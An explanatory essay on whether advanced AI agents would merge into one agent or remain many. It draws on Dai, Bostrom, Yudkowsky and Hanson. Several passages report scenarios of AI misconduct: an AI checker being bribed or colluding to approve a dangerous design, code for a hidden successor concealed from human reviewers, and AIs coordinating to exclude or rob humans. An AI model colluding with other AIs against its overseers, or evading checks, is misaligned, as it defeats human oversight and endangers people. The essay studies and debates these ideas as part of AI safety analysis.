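# Would Advanced AI Agents Merge or Stay Separate? The Arguments for Lasting Plurality

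## What it means for AI agents to merge, to trade or to stay separate

An AI agent is a software system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. If many very capable agents come to exist with different goals, they will have to deal with one another, whether by trading, signing agreements, fighting or combining. Since the 2000s, some AI theorists have argued that they would combine. Two agents would hand everything they own to a single agent that pursues a mixture of both goals, and others would join, perhaps until only one remained. Other writers expect many separate agents to last, as many firms and states do. Both camps are predicting what will happen. The same writers often also hold strong views on a different question, whether a world with one agent would be better or worse than a world with many.

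Most of the vocabulary comes from economics and decision theory, and the term that matters most is the utility function.

### Goals as utility functions

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Since an agent rarely knows for certain what an action will lead to, it multiplies the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the products to get the action's expected utility.

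The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a cook deciding whether to crack one more egg into an omelet, though the egg may be rotten. Suppose that a large omelet has a utility of 10 for the cook, a small one 6 and a ruined one 0. If the egg has a 90% chance of being fresh, cracking it has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, which is higher than the 6 from settling for the small omelet. If the chance is only 50%, the expected utility falls to 5, and the cook should leave the egg out. An agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility is called an expected utility maximizer.

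The scale of the numbers is arbitrary. Multiplying all of the cook's utilities by ten changes none of the cook's choices, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the weather. Philosophers disagree about whether utilities measure something real, such as the strength of a desire, or only summarize a pattern of choices.

Developers train the large language models behind today's AI agents on text and feedback, without giving them an explicit utility function that assigns a number to each outcome. Researchers can try to infer one from a model's choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, then fitted a utility function to the answers. The fit improved as models grew larger, and the largest models showed circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) in less than 1% of sampled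 triples. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had already emerged in these models.

Later tests suggest that conclusion is too strong. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) built "ladders" of seven versions of an outcome, each slightly more attractive than the last, and compared every rung with fixed alternatives. A model with coherent preferences should never choose a better rung less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 mini passed in 74.3% of cases with reasoning on, and the smallest model in that family passed in 25.3% with reasoning off. The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure.

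Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences affect their behavior. They fitted utility functions to the choices of seven models, and the functions predicted about 94% of held-out choices. Then they told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other text won a competition. Texts written for an outcome the model ranked high beat texts written for one it ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Texts written under a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of their comparisons. The experiment covers little besides writing quality, but it gives reason not to assume that a utility function fitted to a model's choices describes what motivates it.

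Theorists who write about agents combining their utility functions are either describing future systems or simplifying. Some expect advanced agents to acquire explicit goals, because explicit goals are easier to protect from tampering and easier to bargain over. Agents without explicit goals could still design a joint successor whose values lie somewhere between their own.

### The choice between trading and merging

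In *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) began with two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and for enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things that the other does not. For example, a buyer and a seller who both conceal their true limits can miss a sale that would have suited them both. If the corporations merge, some of these costs disappear, but agency costs rise because managers and employees have their own aims and the owners can't watch everything they do. The firm pays for supervision and audits but still doesn't get quite what the owners want, and economists call this remaining gap agency slack.

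Dai thought merging would be much more attractive to AIs than to firms. In his account, two AIs merge by creating a third that tries to maximize a weighted average of their utility functions. They then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. He also allowed that the two AIs could instead rewrite themselves to pursue the same combined function. Merging, then, means that two or more agents, the founders, hand their resources to one new or modified agent that pursues a compromise between their goals.

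Suppose agent A's only goal is to build telescopes and agent B's only goal is to grow rice. Each owns one mountain plot and one valley plot. A mountain plot has room for 10 good telescopes or yields 2 tonnes of rice, while a valley plot has room for 2 good telescopes or yields 10 tonnes. Working alone, A ends up with 12 telescopes and B with 12 tonnes of rice. If they merge, they build agent C, whose utility function is 0.5 × telescopes + 0.5 × tonnes of rice, and transfer all four plots to it, so A and B no longer own anything. On a mountain plot, C compares 0.5 × 10 = 5 for telescopes with 0.5 × 2 = 1 for rice, and builds telescopes. In the valleys it grows rice. The result is 20 telescopes and 20 tonnes of rice, which serves both founders' goals better than working alone.

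The weights of 0.5 aren't neutral, because their effect depends on the units in which A and B measure utility. Suppose B had measured its rice in sacks of 100 kilograms. B would make the same choices, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. But a mountain plot would now give C a utility of 0.5 × 20 = 10 for rice and 5 for telescopes, so C would plant rice everywhere and A would get nothing. Merging therefore doesn't remove the need to bargain, because A and B must first agree on units and weights.

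One proposal sets the weights according to each agent's power. LessWrong's *Values handshakes* reproduces a story by the blogger Scott Alexander in which a paperclip-making AI meets a thumbtack-making AI. If both know that the first has a 60% chance of winning a war between them, they can skip the war and become one AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Fixed weights are only the simplest kind of compromise, and agents would sometimes refuse them. Dai (2008) gave examples of this in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studied how a machine that serves two players with different beliefs should shift its priorities between them over time.

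### Arrangements that fall short of a merger

A and B could instead have swapped plots, so that A held both mountains and B both valleys, and reached the same 20 and 20. That would be a trade, or a treaty if they wrote down lasting promises about it. The United Nations convention on the law of treaties defines a treaty as a written international agreement between states, but for AI agents the word needs a looser sense, an agreement under which each party promises some conduct but keeps its own goal and assets. Because B still has assets and cares only about rice, A has to consider what B might do next year and may spend something on checking, which is called a monitoring cost.

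In joint ownership, the parties share a single asset. A and B might build and share a road but manage their plots separately. Small companies do this on a larger scale when they form a temporary alliance to fill an order too big for any one of them, then dissolve it.

A federation comes closer to a merger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes federal orders as combining "shared rule and self-rule", with final authority divided between the members and their common institutions. The members survive, with their own aims and a protected sphere in which to pursue them. After a full merger, no members remain to claim that protection, unless the founders wrote it into the new agent's goal.

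Many copies of one AI model working on a project can look like a merged agent from outside, but the group didn't form through a compromise between agents with different goals. The copies also don't necessarily share a goal. If each copy aims to finish its own assignment, two copies can compete for the same computer time, and they face the choice between trading and merging like any other pair of agents.

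In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai later presented merging as one example of how AIs might coordinate more easily and on a greater scale than humans can. AIs might therefore cooperate very well without ever merging, so evidence that they are good at making deals is not yet evidence that they will become one agent.

### From many agents to one

Merging and staying separate are also only the two ends of a scale. Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (1999), in *Coalition structure generation with worst case guarantees*, studied how software agents could divide themselves into cooperating groups. Three agents can do it in five ways: all separate, all together, or any one of three pairs with the third agent outside. Ten agents can do it in 115,975 ways, and all but two of these fall between complete separation and a single group. The count doesn't show which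 grouping is likely.

A bloc is a merged group that still has at least one rival outside it. Starting from many agents, mergers might stop at a few dozen blocs, or at two. Dai suspected they could stall at two because no neutral third party would remain to vouch for the last deal. Plurality is the lasting state in which many agents with different goals hold power and resources separately. If the agents merged within a decade, their separation would count as a transitional stage.

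The singleton is at the far end. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term, and in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) he defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory, so it can solve the world's main coordination problems. A completed merger of every agent would be a singleton, but a singleton need not be a merger. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, one AI that surpasses all its competitors, and a moral code so widely shared that it enforces itself. He also stressed that a singleton can contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

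This resolves some apparent disagreements, because a person can expect both a single authority and millions of distinct agents trading under its laws. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the historical growth of political units from bands to nation states, and to technologies such as better surveillance. His argument did not involve voluntary mergers between AIs, so it doesn't by itself support the claim that AIs would merge.

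### When a merger pays

Coordination costs, the resources that agents spend on communicating, bargaining, deciding and aligning their actions, can make merging worse than staying separate. A classical argument holds that agents should always merge, because a merged group can at worst carry on with what its members were doing separately. Sandholm and colleagues reported this argument and explained why it often fails. Forming a group takes communication and sometimes brings penalties, such as those under antitrust law. A large group's planning problem may also be harder to solve than its members' separate problems, and the group may lack the time to solve it.

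The comparison comes down to a simple rule. Agents merge if the gain over the best available trade or treaty exceeds the cost of carrying out the merger plus the cost of running the result. In symbols:

V(merger) − V(best deal) > F + R

Here V(merger) is the value of the pooled resources for the founders' goals before costs, V(best deal) is the value for those goals of the founders' best agreement as separate agents after costs, F is the one-off cost of merging, and R is the cost of running the merged agent.

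The gain from merging depends on the alternative. Suppose a telescope and a tonne of rice count as equal. A and B produce 24 units between them when they work alone, and the merged agent produces 40, a gain of 16. Swapping plots also produces 40. If haggling and checking use up 6 of those units, the swap leaves 34, and the true gain from merging is 6. An argument that compares merging with war or isolation makes it look better than it is, because agents clever enough to merge could probably sign a treaty instead.

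Whether a merger is worthwhile also depends on how long the agents expect to exist. Suppose a treaty uses 6 units of resources a year, the merged agent uses 2 a year to run, and the merger itself uses 40. The founders save 4 units a year and break even after ten years. If the merged agent uses 6 or more a year, they never break even. For agents that expect to exist for a very long time, the choice depends on the yearly amounts, because the one-time amount becomes small by comparison. The exception is a merger that carries a risk of betrayal during the handover, because a founder that loses everything in the first week has no later years in which to recover the loss.

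The rule has to hold for each founder as well as for the total, because a founder who would lose by merging will refuse. This is why the weights matter so much. The rule is also harder to apply when there are rivals. Sandholm and colleagues assumed that what a group can achieve does not depend on outsiders, and noted that this fails where groups draw on the same resources or have conflicting goals. Powerful agents with opposed aims are such a case. Two of them might gain little from merging in a peaceful world but a great deal once their neighbors have formed a bloc.

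Writers who expect mergers and writers who expect plurality could both accept this rule, because they disagree about the sizes of its terms. How much a treaty wastes depends partly on how easy resources are to defend. F includes the danger of being cheated, and R includes the difficulty of controlling a vast system and keeping its goal fixed. Bostrom expected a singleton but left open how large the difficulty in R would be. He wrote that some singletons would carry extra layers of bureaucracy, and that whether this inefficiency outweighs the gains from coordination depends on how the singleton is built and how severe the problems are that only a singleton can solve.

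## The case that advanced agents would merge

The case for merging starts from the difference between recurring and one-time costs. In his 2008 message, Dai argued that AIs that trade would bear transaction costs for as long as they trade. He argued that AIs that merge would avoid these costs, and also the agency costs that burden merged companies, because they could build an agent whose only aims are the ones they agreed on.

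### One check instead of many

If A and B, the agents with the telescopes and the rice, swap plots and stay separate, each has to keep watching the other. If they build C instead, each only has to establish once, during construction, that C will try to maximize the agreed function. After the handover, neither A nor B has the means to break the deal.

Dai thought this check would be much easier than the one a treaty requires, which is finding out what program an existing AI is running. An existing AI could display a harmless program while running a different one, whereas A and B can build C in the open from a design both have read.

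The same reasoning extends to whole societies, because if merging benefits A and B, it should also benefit C and D, and each merger leaves fewer agents. Dai concluded that, if his analysis was correct, "it may be that" any society of AIs will voluntarily merge into a singleton, which would maximize a weighted average of all the original utility functions.

He extended the idea to minds that can't pool themselves into a new agent but can rewrite their own goals. A group of them could all adopt the same combined function, as long as someone, perhaps a trusted third party, could verify and enforce the change. This is the case in which merging might stall at two blocs.

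Dai also had doubts about treating an AI as a pure maximizer, because some of its aims, such as answering philosophical questions, may not work like quantities to increase. He suggested that once an AI had satisfied those aims, its remaining work might look like maximizing after all. The refusals that Dai described less than two months later concern only the form of the compromise. The same AIs would agree to merge into an agent that standard decision theory counts as irrational, so they still have an incentive to merge.

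Dai later gave an example about war that shows why he thought so little of treaties. Two countries, A and B, both know that if they fought, A would conquer B with a probability of 0.9 and the war would cost each side $1 trillion. They could save the $2 trillion by rolling a ten-sided die instead and awarding everything to the winner on the same odds. But if A lost the roll, it would still have the stronger army and could attack anyway. B would then have to win both the roll and the war to survive, a 1% chance (0.1 × 0.1), compared with 10% if it simply fought. B therefore has no reason to accept the die. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit all sides fails because nobody could hold one side to it later.

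If both armies instead passed to a single agent that pursues a 90–10 compromise, A would have nothing left to attack with. Dai said that he wanted to replace the courts that enforce agreements, and that he hadn't solved bargaining. The risk of betrayal also remains, but only while the armies change hands.

### A world without law between AIs

In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai judged that AIs would probably be able to coordinate easily and drew two consequences from this.

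The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that humans could live safely among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace with humans under the same law that they used among themselves. Dai replied that AIs able to merge their utility functions would have no reason to use laws to keep the peace with one another, so there would be no such law to protect humans. He concluded that, to the extent that AIs can merge, working to preserve human institutions for this purpose would likely be futile. A merged agent might still need rules for its own parts, but those would be more like a company's internal procedures than a law between independent parties.

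The second consequence is that if coordinating well is a large part of what makes an AI powerful, AIs that can't do so will lose ground. Dai's example was a corrigible AI, one that lets a human shut it down or change how it works and ensures that its successors do too. It seemingly couldn't merge with an AI that isn't corrigible or that answers to someone else, because the other AI would be putting its resources into a successor that a human it doesn't answer to could shut down or change.

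This means the argument no longer depends on every AI wanting to merge. If only a few can merge, and merging makes them stronger, those few would come to hold most of the resources, while AIs that prefer independence, or whose makers built them to stay separate, would become less important. Dai added that AI designers will be able to explore a far wider range of minds than biological evolution did. Some of those minds should be much better than humans at coordinating, and designers will want them because they outcompete others.

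One objection from evolutionary theory is that cooperation often fails to spread even when all organisms would be better off cooperating, because each does better still by taking the benefits without contributing. Dai answered that he meant only cooperation with some mechanism to make it mutual. This is a fair reply, but it makes the competitive advantage depend on the mechanism working. If mergers often go wrong, AIs that attempt them could lose ground to those that don't.

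A forum user raised a different doubt in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* (2023). The user argued that AIs seem increasingly unlikely to have explicit utility functions, so the idea of AIs merging their utility functions may be no more useful than the idea of humans doing so. The user also compared AIs reading each other's source code to humans trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans.

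Dai replied that explicit goals would probably emerge as AIs repeatedly improved themselves, partly because such goals protect against value drift, a change over time in the goals an agent pursues. He added that AIs without explicit goals could still jointly build a successor. The nearest human equivalent might be raising children together, but he expected AIs to do their version much more easily and effectively, and with far fewer resources. He thought AIs with simple goals, such as making paperclips, would have an advantage both in developing explicit goals and in building a successor.

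The second reply keeps merging possible but makes it less precise. With explicit functions, A and B can check C's goal against the formula they agreed on. Without them, each has to judge whether a complicated new mind is a fair mixture of two other complicated minds, and each may suspect that the other can better predict how C will behave.

### One AGI in many copies

Dai (2019) made another argument, in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, that involves no compromise between goals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work that humans do. Dai asked what would happen to companies if copies of one AGI did all the jobs and all tried to do what a single person wanted.

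Many industries have economies of scale, which means that larger firms produce more cheaply. They spread fixed costs such as research over more sales, for example, and a network becomes more useful as it grows. Dai also mentioned a less obvious source, that monopolies in different industries waste less after they merge.

Suppose one firm is the only maker of steel and another is the only maker of tools. Each tool needs one unit of steel, which costs $2 to make, and the toolmaker has no other costs. At a price of P dollars, customers buy 10 − P tools. The steelmaker does best by charging $6 per unit. The toolmaker adds its own markup and charges $8, so it sells two tools. The steelmaker earns $8 and the toolmaker $4, a total of $12. If the firms merge, the tool division gets its steel at cost, and the most profitable price for a tool falls from $8 to $6. The merged firm sells four tools, and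 total profit rises from $12 to $16.

Human firms could do this too, so something must stop them from merging into ever larger ones. Dai argued that the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, mostly because their values differ. Employees shirk, managers pay auditors to catch them, and people conceal information that would help the firm but hurt their own careers. Copies of one AGI with a shared aim could simply ask one another for the truth. Dai expected this to eliminate "almost all" of a company's internal coordination costs, allowing it to grow much larger.

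Taken to the limit, the argument leads to one AGI running an entire economy. Dai saw no reason why that wouldn't be best if output is the only consideration. He called it "quite plausible" that some countries would foresee this, nationalize all their productive resources and place them under one AGI, perhaps one that answers to a supreme leader. Such countries could outcompete those that didn't.

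Bostrom had already made part of this case in *Superintelligence*, as a reader of Dai's post pointed out. He argued that an AI's modules need not have preferences that differ from those of the whole system, so an AI project could avoid many of the inefficiencies that hold back large human organizations. It would also have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to bribe.

Dai thought that this gives AGI an edge over emulations, or ems, which are computer simulations of particular human brains that behave as those people would. An organization of ems can either fill every post with copies of one person, who share values but aren't the best at every job, or hire the best em for each job and have to coordinate different people. Copies of an AGI, Dai wrote, can probably specialize while keeping the same values.

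### Rohin Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found the argument "quite compelling" for human-level AGIs that reliably try to do what their users want. But he asked Dai whether disloyalty is really the problem in large organizations. When Shah worked in large companies, his aims hadn't conflicted with theirs, but the company's plan, so far as it had one, was too large and complex for him to understand. Loyal copies would face the same difficulty, since explaining the whole plan to each of them could take a great deal of effort.

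Dai answered with Hanson's "divisions" model. Each division of a giant firm operates like a separate company, and a chief executive steps in only on the rare occasions when coordinating the divisions would create value, so the firm never needs one huge plan. This argument is close to the classical one for always merging, and it fails if the merged firm can't reproduce everything that separation provided.

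Shah suggested that the owner of a merged firm might learn less about which parts of it work well, because its divisions survive or fail together, while independent companies that do a job badly go out of business. Dai pointed out that the firm could keep separate accounts and close a division that loses money. Shah accepted this, though he had imagined that each division would become a monopoly, leaving the firm with no replacement for it. He guessed that the effect was small in any case, and by the end he was more convinced that disloyalty harms large organizations much more than other coordination problems do. Dai was still not certain. Hanson had written that even perfectly matched values are compatible with quite poor coordination, and Dai had asked him what the other factors were but got no answer.

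The researcher Eric Drexler had proposed an economy of many specialized AI services instead of copies of one general system. Shah thought Dai's argument wouldn't hold there, because services built for different tasks would have different aims and would again need supervision. Dai agreed, and took this as a reason to expect competition to favor a unified AGI over specialized services.

They disagreed more about politics. Shah expected existing institutions to stop companies from becoming that large, as they already stop monopolies that want to merge. Dai replied that the law, as he understood it, forbids mergers that reduce competition, and monopolies in different industries don't compete with each other. Neither was confident about the law. Shah was more worried about governments, which could centralize an economy without anyone's permission.

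Dai thought rivalry between countries would push governments in that direction. He recalled that many people in the West supported central planning when the Soviet planned economy seemed like it might overtake the West. He admitted that the episode is also a warning against predicting the future from theory, as he was doing. Shah agreed that military competition would create such pressure, but he doubted that economic competition would, since inefficient countries don't disappear. Dai said they would fall behind in resources and bargaining power until their opinions hardly mattered. Shah replied that nothing like natural selection would force governments to respond to such a distant penalty, so they would respond only if they foresaw it and trusted the argument. Dai conceded that he had oversimplified, and pointed to more immediate motives such as military power, prestige and domestic politics.

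Even if Dai is right, this argument alone doesn't imply a singleton. The world could end up with several enormous owners, each with its own AGI and goals. Reducing them to one would take a war, a decisive lead for one of them, or a merger of the kind Dai described in 2008.

### Twenty superintelligences

The AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) listed reasons to expect that AGI will lead to catastrophe in *AGI Ruin*, and two of them concern plans to have many AIs keep one another in check.

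He imagined a world of twenty superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any human, with different utility functions. He wrote that the "natural and obvious equilibrium" of such a world looks like the twenty cooperating with each other but not with humanity. An equilibrium is a state in which no participant can do better by changing only its own behavior. Humans would be left out because the AIs' deals would depend on reasoning about one another's code, which humans can't do reliably.

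Yudkowsky's other claim was that any system of sufficiently intelligent agents "can probably behave as a single agent". Suppose humans ask one AI to design microscopic machines and another to check the design for danger. The designer secretly wants staples and the checker secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify that commitment, it has reason to approve even a dangerous design. Alternatively, the designer could hide code for a new superintelligence in the design, where only a superhuman checker would notice it. The new superintelligence would divide the universe between them. This second method amounts to a merger, because both AIs end up relying on a successor that both accept, and they do so without exchanging messages.

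Yudkowsky stated the claim about the twenty without a hedge and qualified the one about single agents with "probably". Both claims are weaker than a prediction of merging, because agents can act as one while it suits them and still keep their own goals and resources. European powers fought each other for centuries, yet they divided most of Africa between them by agreement and remained separate states afterward.

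Other safety researchers disagreed about these claims. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) reports how eight members of a Google DeepMind research team rated every item on Yudkowsky's list. The claim that many agents can act as one was among the most divisive. Their published comment on the twenty superintelligences was "unclear". Eight opinions are limited evidence, particularly as the team found that people often accepted an argument as stated but disagreed about how much danger followed from it.

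Yudkowsky was more tentative about merging itself in 2025, when he and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the book's website, they wrote that it "seems plausible" that one AI will use an early breakthrough to dominate its competitors. If several AIs exist, they "might" collaborate on a single successor with their combined goals, or "perhaps" they will find a way to fuse their minds directly and will want to do so to avoid the losses from competing. Yudkowsky and Soares called whether a single dominant AI would emerge a "hard call" and said they weren't claiming that it would necessarily happen.

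Yudkowsky and Soares argued confidently that even if many AIs persisted and enforced property rights among themselves, they would have no need to extend those rights to humans, because humans would be too weak to insist on them. The AIs might inspect one another's minds, redesign themselves to be visibly trustworthy, or oversee the building of a third AI that both sides trust. The first two methods would help separate AIs keep treaties, and only the third is a merger.

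They think it matters little which of these happens, and they explain why in a footnote. They use "a single AI" to mean any amount of powerful cognitive machinery that doesn't seriously compete with itself, so a thousand copies working toward the same end would qualify. They regard the boundary as largely a matter of words, but it matters for predicting whether plurality will last. Twenty agents that keep a treaty may break it when their circumstances change, whereas a merged agent has no separate interests to return to.

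Their own best guess is that a singleton would come from one AI pulling far ahead, not from a merger. *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, on the same website, explains why the book's fictional disaster has only one superintelligence, called Sable. They suspect that an AI past some threshold of ability pulls away from the rest, much as humans pulled away from chimpanzees. They point out that ChatGPT was almost alone in its class when OpenAI released it, though they acknowledge that competitors later caught up. They also allow that many companies might improve their AIs in step, but think this would change little in the later part of the story. The website offers merging as a possibility if no AI gets far enough ahead.

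### The premises

These writers rely on different assumptions. Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences need only trust one another's promises, while Dai's giant company needs copies that stay loyal to its owner. The prediction that independent agents with different goals will voluntarily merge into one depends on all five of the following premises.

1. Legible goals. Each founder can present what it wants in a form that the others can read and combine with their own goals. If a founder's goals are scattered through a neural network that nobody can interpret, the others can't distinguish an honest account of them from a convenient one.

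2. Cheap checking. The founders can verify, at a cost that they pay once, that the new agent will pursue the agreed goal. They might do so by inspecting source code or by supervising the construction together. The premise has to be about new agents in particular. If AIs can also inspect existing agents cheaply, treaties become cheaper to monitor, and the founders have less reason to merge.

3. Safe handover. The founders can transfer their resources without opening a defection window, a period in which one of them could gain by breaking the agreement. An agent that hands over its army first needs some assurance that the other will follow.

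4. Lasting compromise. All the founders accept the same goal, and the new agent keeps pursuing it while it rewrites itself, makes copies and delegates work. Dai's single check happens at construction, but the savings it is supposed to bring arrive over centuries, so the goal has to hold for as long as the treaty would have run.

5. Large gains. The merged agent does better for every founder than the best treaty they could have signed, by enough to cover the cost and danger of merging. The argument from competition asks for more than this. Merged agents must be so much stronger than allied but separate ones that the holdouts can't keep up.

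## Robin Hanson's case for many competing agents

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects a future in which very many agents compete, trade and settle disputes through law. He usually starts from how firms, markets and courts work today and asks what would change if the workers were software. He thinks wages, population and the speed of growth would change enormously, while competition between separate parties would continue. He has rarely gone through the premises of the merging argument one by one.

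### An economy of copied minds

Hanson gave the fullest version of this picture in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), which is about brain emulations ("ems"), not AIs designed from scratch. He assumes that technicians learn to scan brains in fine detail before anybody understands them well enough to redesign them, so engineers can copy ems and speed them up but can't improve them much. He then works out the consequences using ordinary supply and demand.

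Suppose an em engineer earns $100 an hour and the computer she runs on costs $5 an hour. While her wage is far above $5, somebody can profit by making another copy of her. But the copies compete for the same work, which pushes the wage down until it is close to $5 and copying is no longer profitable. Human wages can stay well above the cost of living partly because raising and educating a new worker takes about twenty years. Hanson expects most ems to earn little more than it costs to run them.

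On The Jim Rutt Show podcast, Hanson said that the time needed to grow new humans greatly limits economic growth today. He roughly estimated that an em economy could double every month, compared with every 15 years now. His best guess was that a typical em would run at about 1,000 times human speed, so one doubling of the economy would feel to it like about a century, after which it would need to retire.

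Ems who work together also need their computers to be close together, because a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human's would experience a delay of a tenth of a second as 100 seconds. Hanson puts most ems in a few very dense cities, where firms hire teams of ems, rent hardware and deal with each other by contract. Even an em's existence can depend on a contract, since he expected that people would agree to be copied onto rented hardware only if they thought the copy's life would be worth living.

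This world stays plural for several reasons. Ems inherit human goals, including the wish to survive and be respected, and nobody can extract those goals from a scanned brain and average them. Different people are also best at different jobs. And firms can't redesign their workers' minds, so none can get far ahead of its rivals that way.

The em world is concentrated in other ways. Employers want the best workers, so most ems are copies of perhaps a thousand people or fewer. Copies of the same person trust one another more than they trust strangers. A few cities hold most of the population. But Hanson doesn't expect the groups of copies or the cities to combine into one.

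Part of this plurality is an assumption, because Hanson chose to analyze a competitive world with little global regulation. The book is therefore better evidence about how separate ems would live than about whether anybody could unite them. Carl Shulman pressed this point in 2008, during an online debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Shulman argued that humans could stay rich in an em economy only if ems were obedient and controllable. He added that a state with such control could also fill its computers with loyal nationalist ems who watch one another, and use them to build a singleton.

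Hanson replied that much depends on which technology arrives last. If scanning and brain modeling work well before computers are cheap, ems will replace human workers gradually as computing costs fall, and many firms can take part. If computers are already cheap when one group makes the last breakthrough in modeling, that group could become enormously wealthy overnight. Hanson accepted that the group might then use its wealth to gain an overwhelming military advantage if it saw itself as fighting for total victory. So his em economy stays plural only if no group gets such a lead, or if the group that does would rather make money than seize power.

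The book also applies only indirectly to agents that might merge in the way Dai describes. Ems' goals are hard to read, which is a strong reason for them not to merge, but engineers might design AIs whose goals are easier to read.

### Law between unlike agents

Hanson's argument about law also covers designed AIs. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he described asking his law and economics students what robots they would want in the future. Most wanted weak, short-lived robots with no independent values. At a workshop soon after, two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the main point.

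Hanson asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would look for a place where they already knew people, where their skills sold well, where goods were cheap and where they needn't fear for their lives or property. Someone choosing a country to retire to would care less about selling their skills but still want the rest. Few people in either position would consult a survey of the inhabitants' values.

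Hanson thought other people's values affect us only in limited ways. A hiker loses out when neighbors crowd the same trails, while a food lover benefits when neighbors have similar tastes and shops stock what they both like. Newcomers who can vote might overturn the law, and very unhappy ones might revolt. He thought these effects usually mattered much less than peace and productivity, and he drew the same conclusion about robots. In his view, people should want robots to be skilled and law-abiding while they are about as capable as humans. Once robots are vastly more capable, he expected humans to be like retirees in a foreign country, living on their savings and relying on its courts.

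At the end of the 2008 debate, Hanson gave a more general account of cooperation. Humans evolved ways of bonding in pairs and small groups, but these don't help much in a society of millions. Large societies cooperate because people dislike risk, because their aims conflict mainly over resources that fighting would destroy, and because they have institutions that enforce deals. For example, Hanson raises his own children because they share his values, but he teaches other people's children because someone pays him.

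If this is right, agents don't need to share a goal to avoid war. Courts and property make the best deal between separate agents more valuable, which shrinks the gain from merging. In the example of the telescope and rice plots, A and B could swap land and rely on a court to stop either from taking back the land it gave up.

But the court needs power of its own or support from others. A foreign retiree is safe because citizens also depend on the law and would worry if their government began robbing pensioners. Hanson similarly expects ems to spare humans because killing them would threaten the institutions that ems use to keep the peace among themselves. Law of this kind protects the weak where many stronger parties need it, so the argument depends on plurality among the strong. A reader of Hanson's post made the related objection that markets were fair only where something stopped the powerful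 from cheating. The reader thought this might happen among many competing AIs but wouldn't under a singleton.

Most of Hanson's case depends on AIs fearing that if they seized human property, their own might be next. Suppose humans own 1% of the world's resources and a group of AIs could seize them by spending 0.1%. The AIs would gain 0.9%, but if this fear led them to spend an extra 2% on guarding their property, they would end up worse off. In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a blogger worked through the simpler calculation, which compares the value of a human's property with the resources needed to steal it and with what the human might produce. The blogger had expected law to protect people only while AIs were about as weak as people, but somewhat changed their mind.

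Yudkowsky thought that AIs could rob humans without becoming afraid of one another. He called writing slow, defenseless humans out of the AIs' legal system a "trivial coordination problem." Hanson answered that coordinating to exterminate humans while preserving the institutions would be far from easy. The European powers that divided Africa offer some support for both views. They often kept agreements with one another while breaking those with the peoples they colonized, so powerful groups don't always extend their legal protections to weaker ones. But they also kept fighting each other, which suggests that powerful groups can still struggle to keep peace among themselves after excluding weaker ones.

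In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson proposed two ways to make such an exclusion harder. He suggested that people live intermingled with robots, so that many alliances include both, and that both use the same or similar institutions to keep the peace. This advice concerns how humans can stay safe among many AIs. It gives AIs that can merge no additional reason to stay separate, although mixed alliances might make a merger of AIs alone harder to arrange.

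### Whether one project could pull far ahead

Hanson's cities and courts need many agents of comparable strength. If one AI project improved so quickly that no other agent mattered, it would have no one to bargain with, and the world would become a singleton without any merger. The 2008 debate was mainly about whether this is likely. Yudkowsky expected that an AI could redesign itself, use its new abilities to redesign itself again, and become far more capable than the rest of the world, perhaps within weeks. Near the end, Hanson wrote that their real disagreement was about "locality", meaning whether such growth would happen inside a single project.

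Hanson's opening example was an imaginary company called UberTool, which would make tools for making better tools, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when it could dominate most industries. He asked what evidence would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to improve computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

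He also listed conditions that widen or narrow the best competitor's lead. Leads grow when earlier wins help a competitor win again, when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and when the first to arrive can seize a resource and defend it with little effort. They shrink when competitors buy inputs from one another, share standards, own stakes in each other's success or can copy each other's work. Hanson thought that the inventors of farming and industry gained smaller advantages than the winners of earlier transitions, mainly because information had become much harder to keep secret. Yudkowsky agreed that all of these factors mattered and added others. For example, an AI that took over the world's poorly defended computers might then defend them against other AIs.

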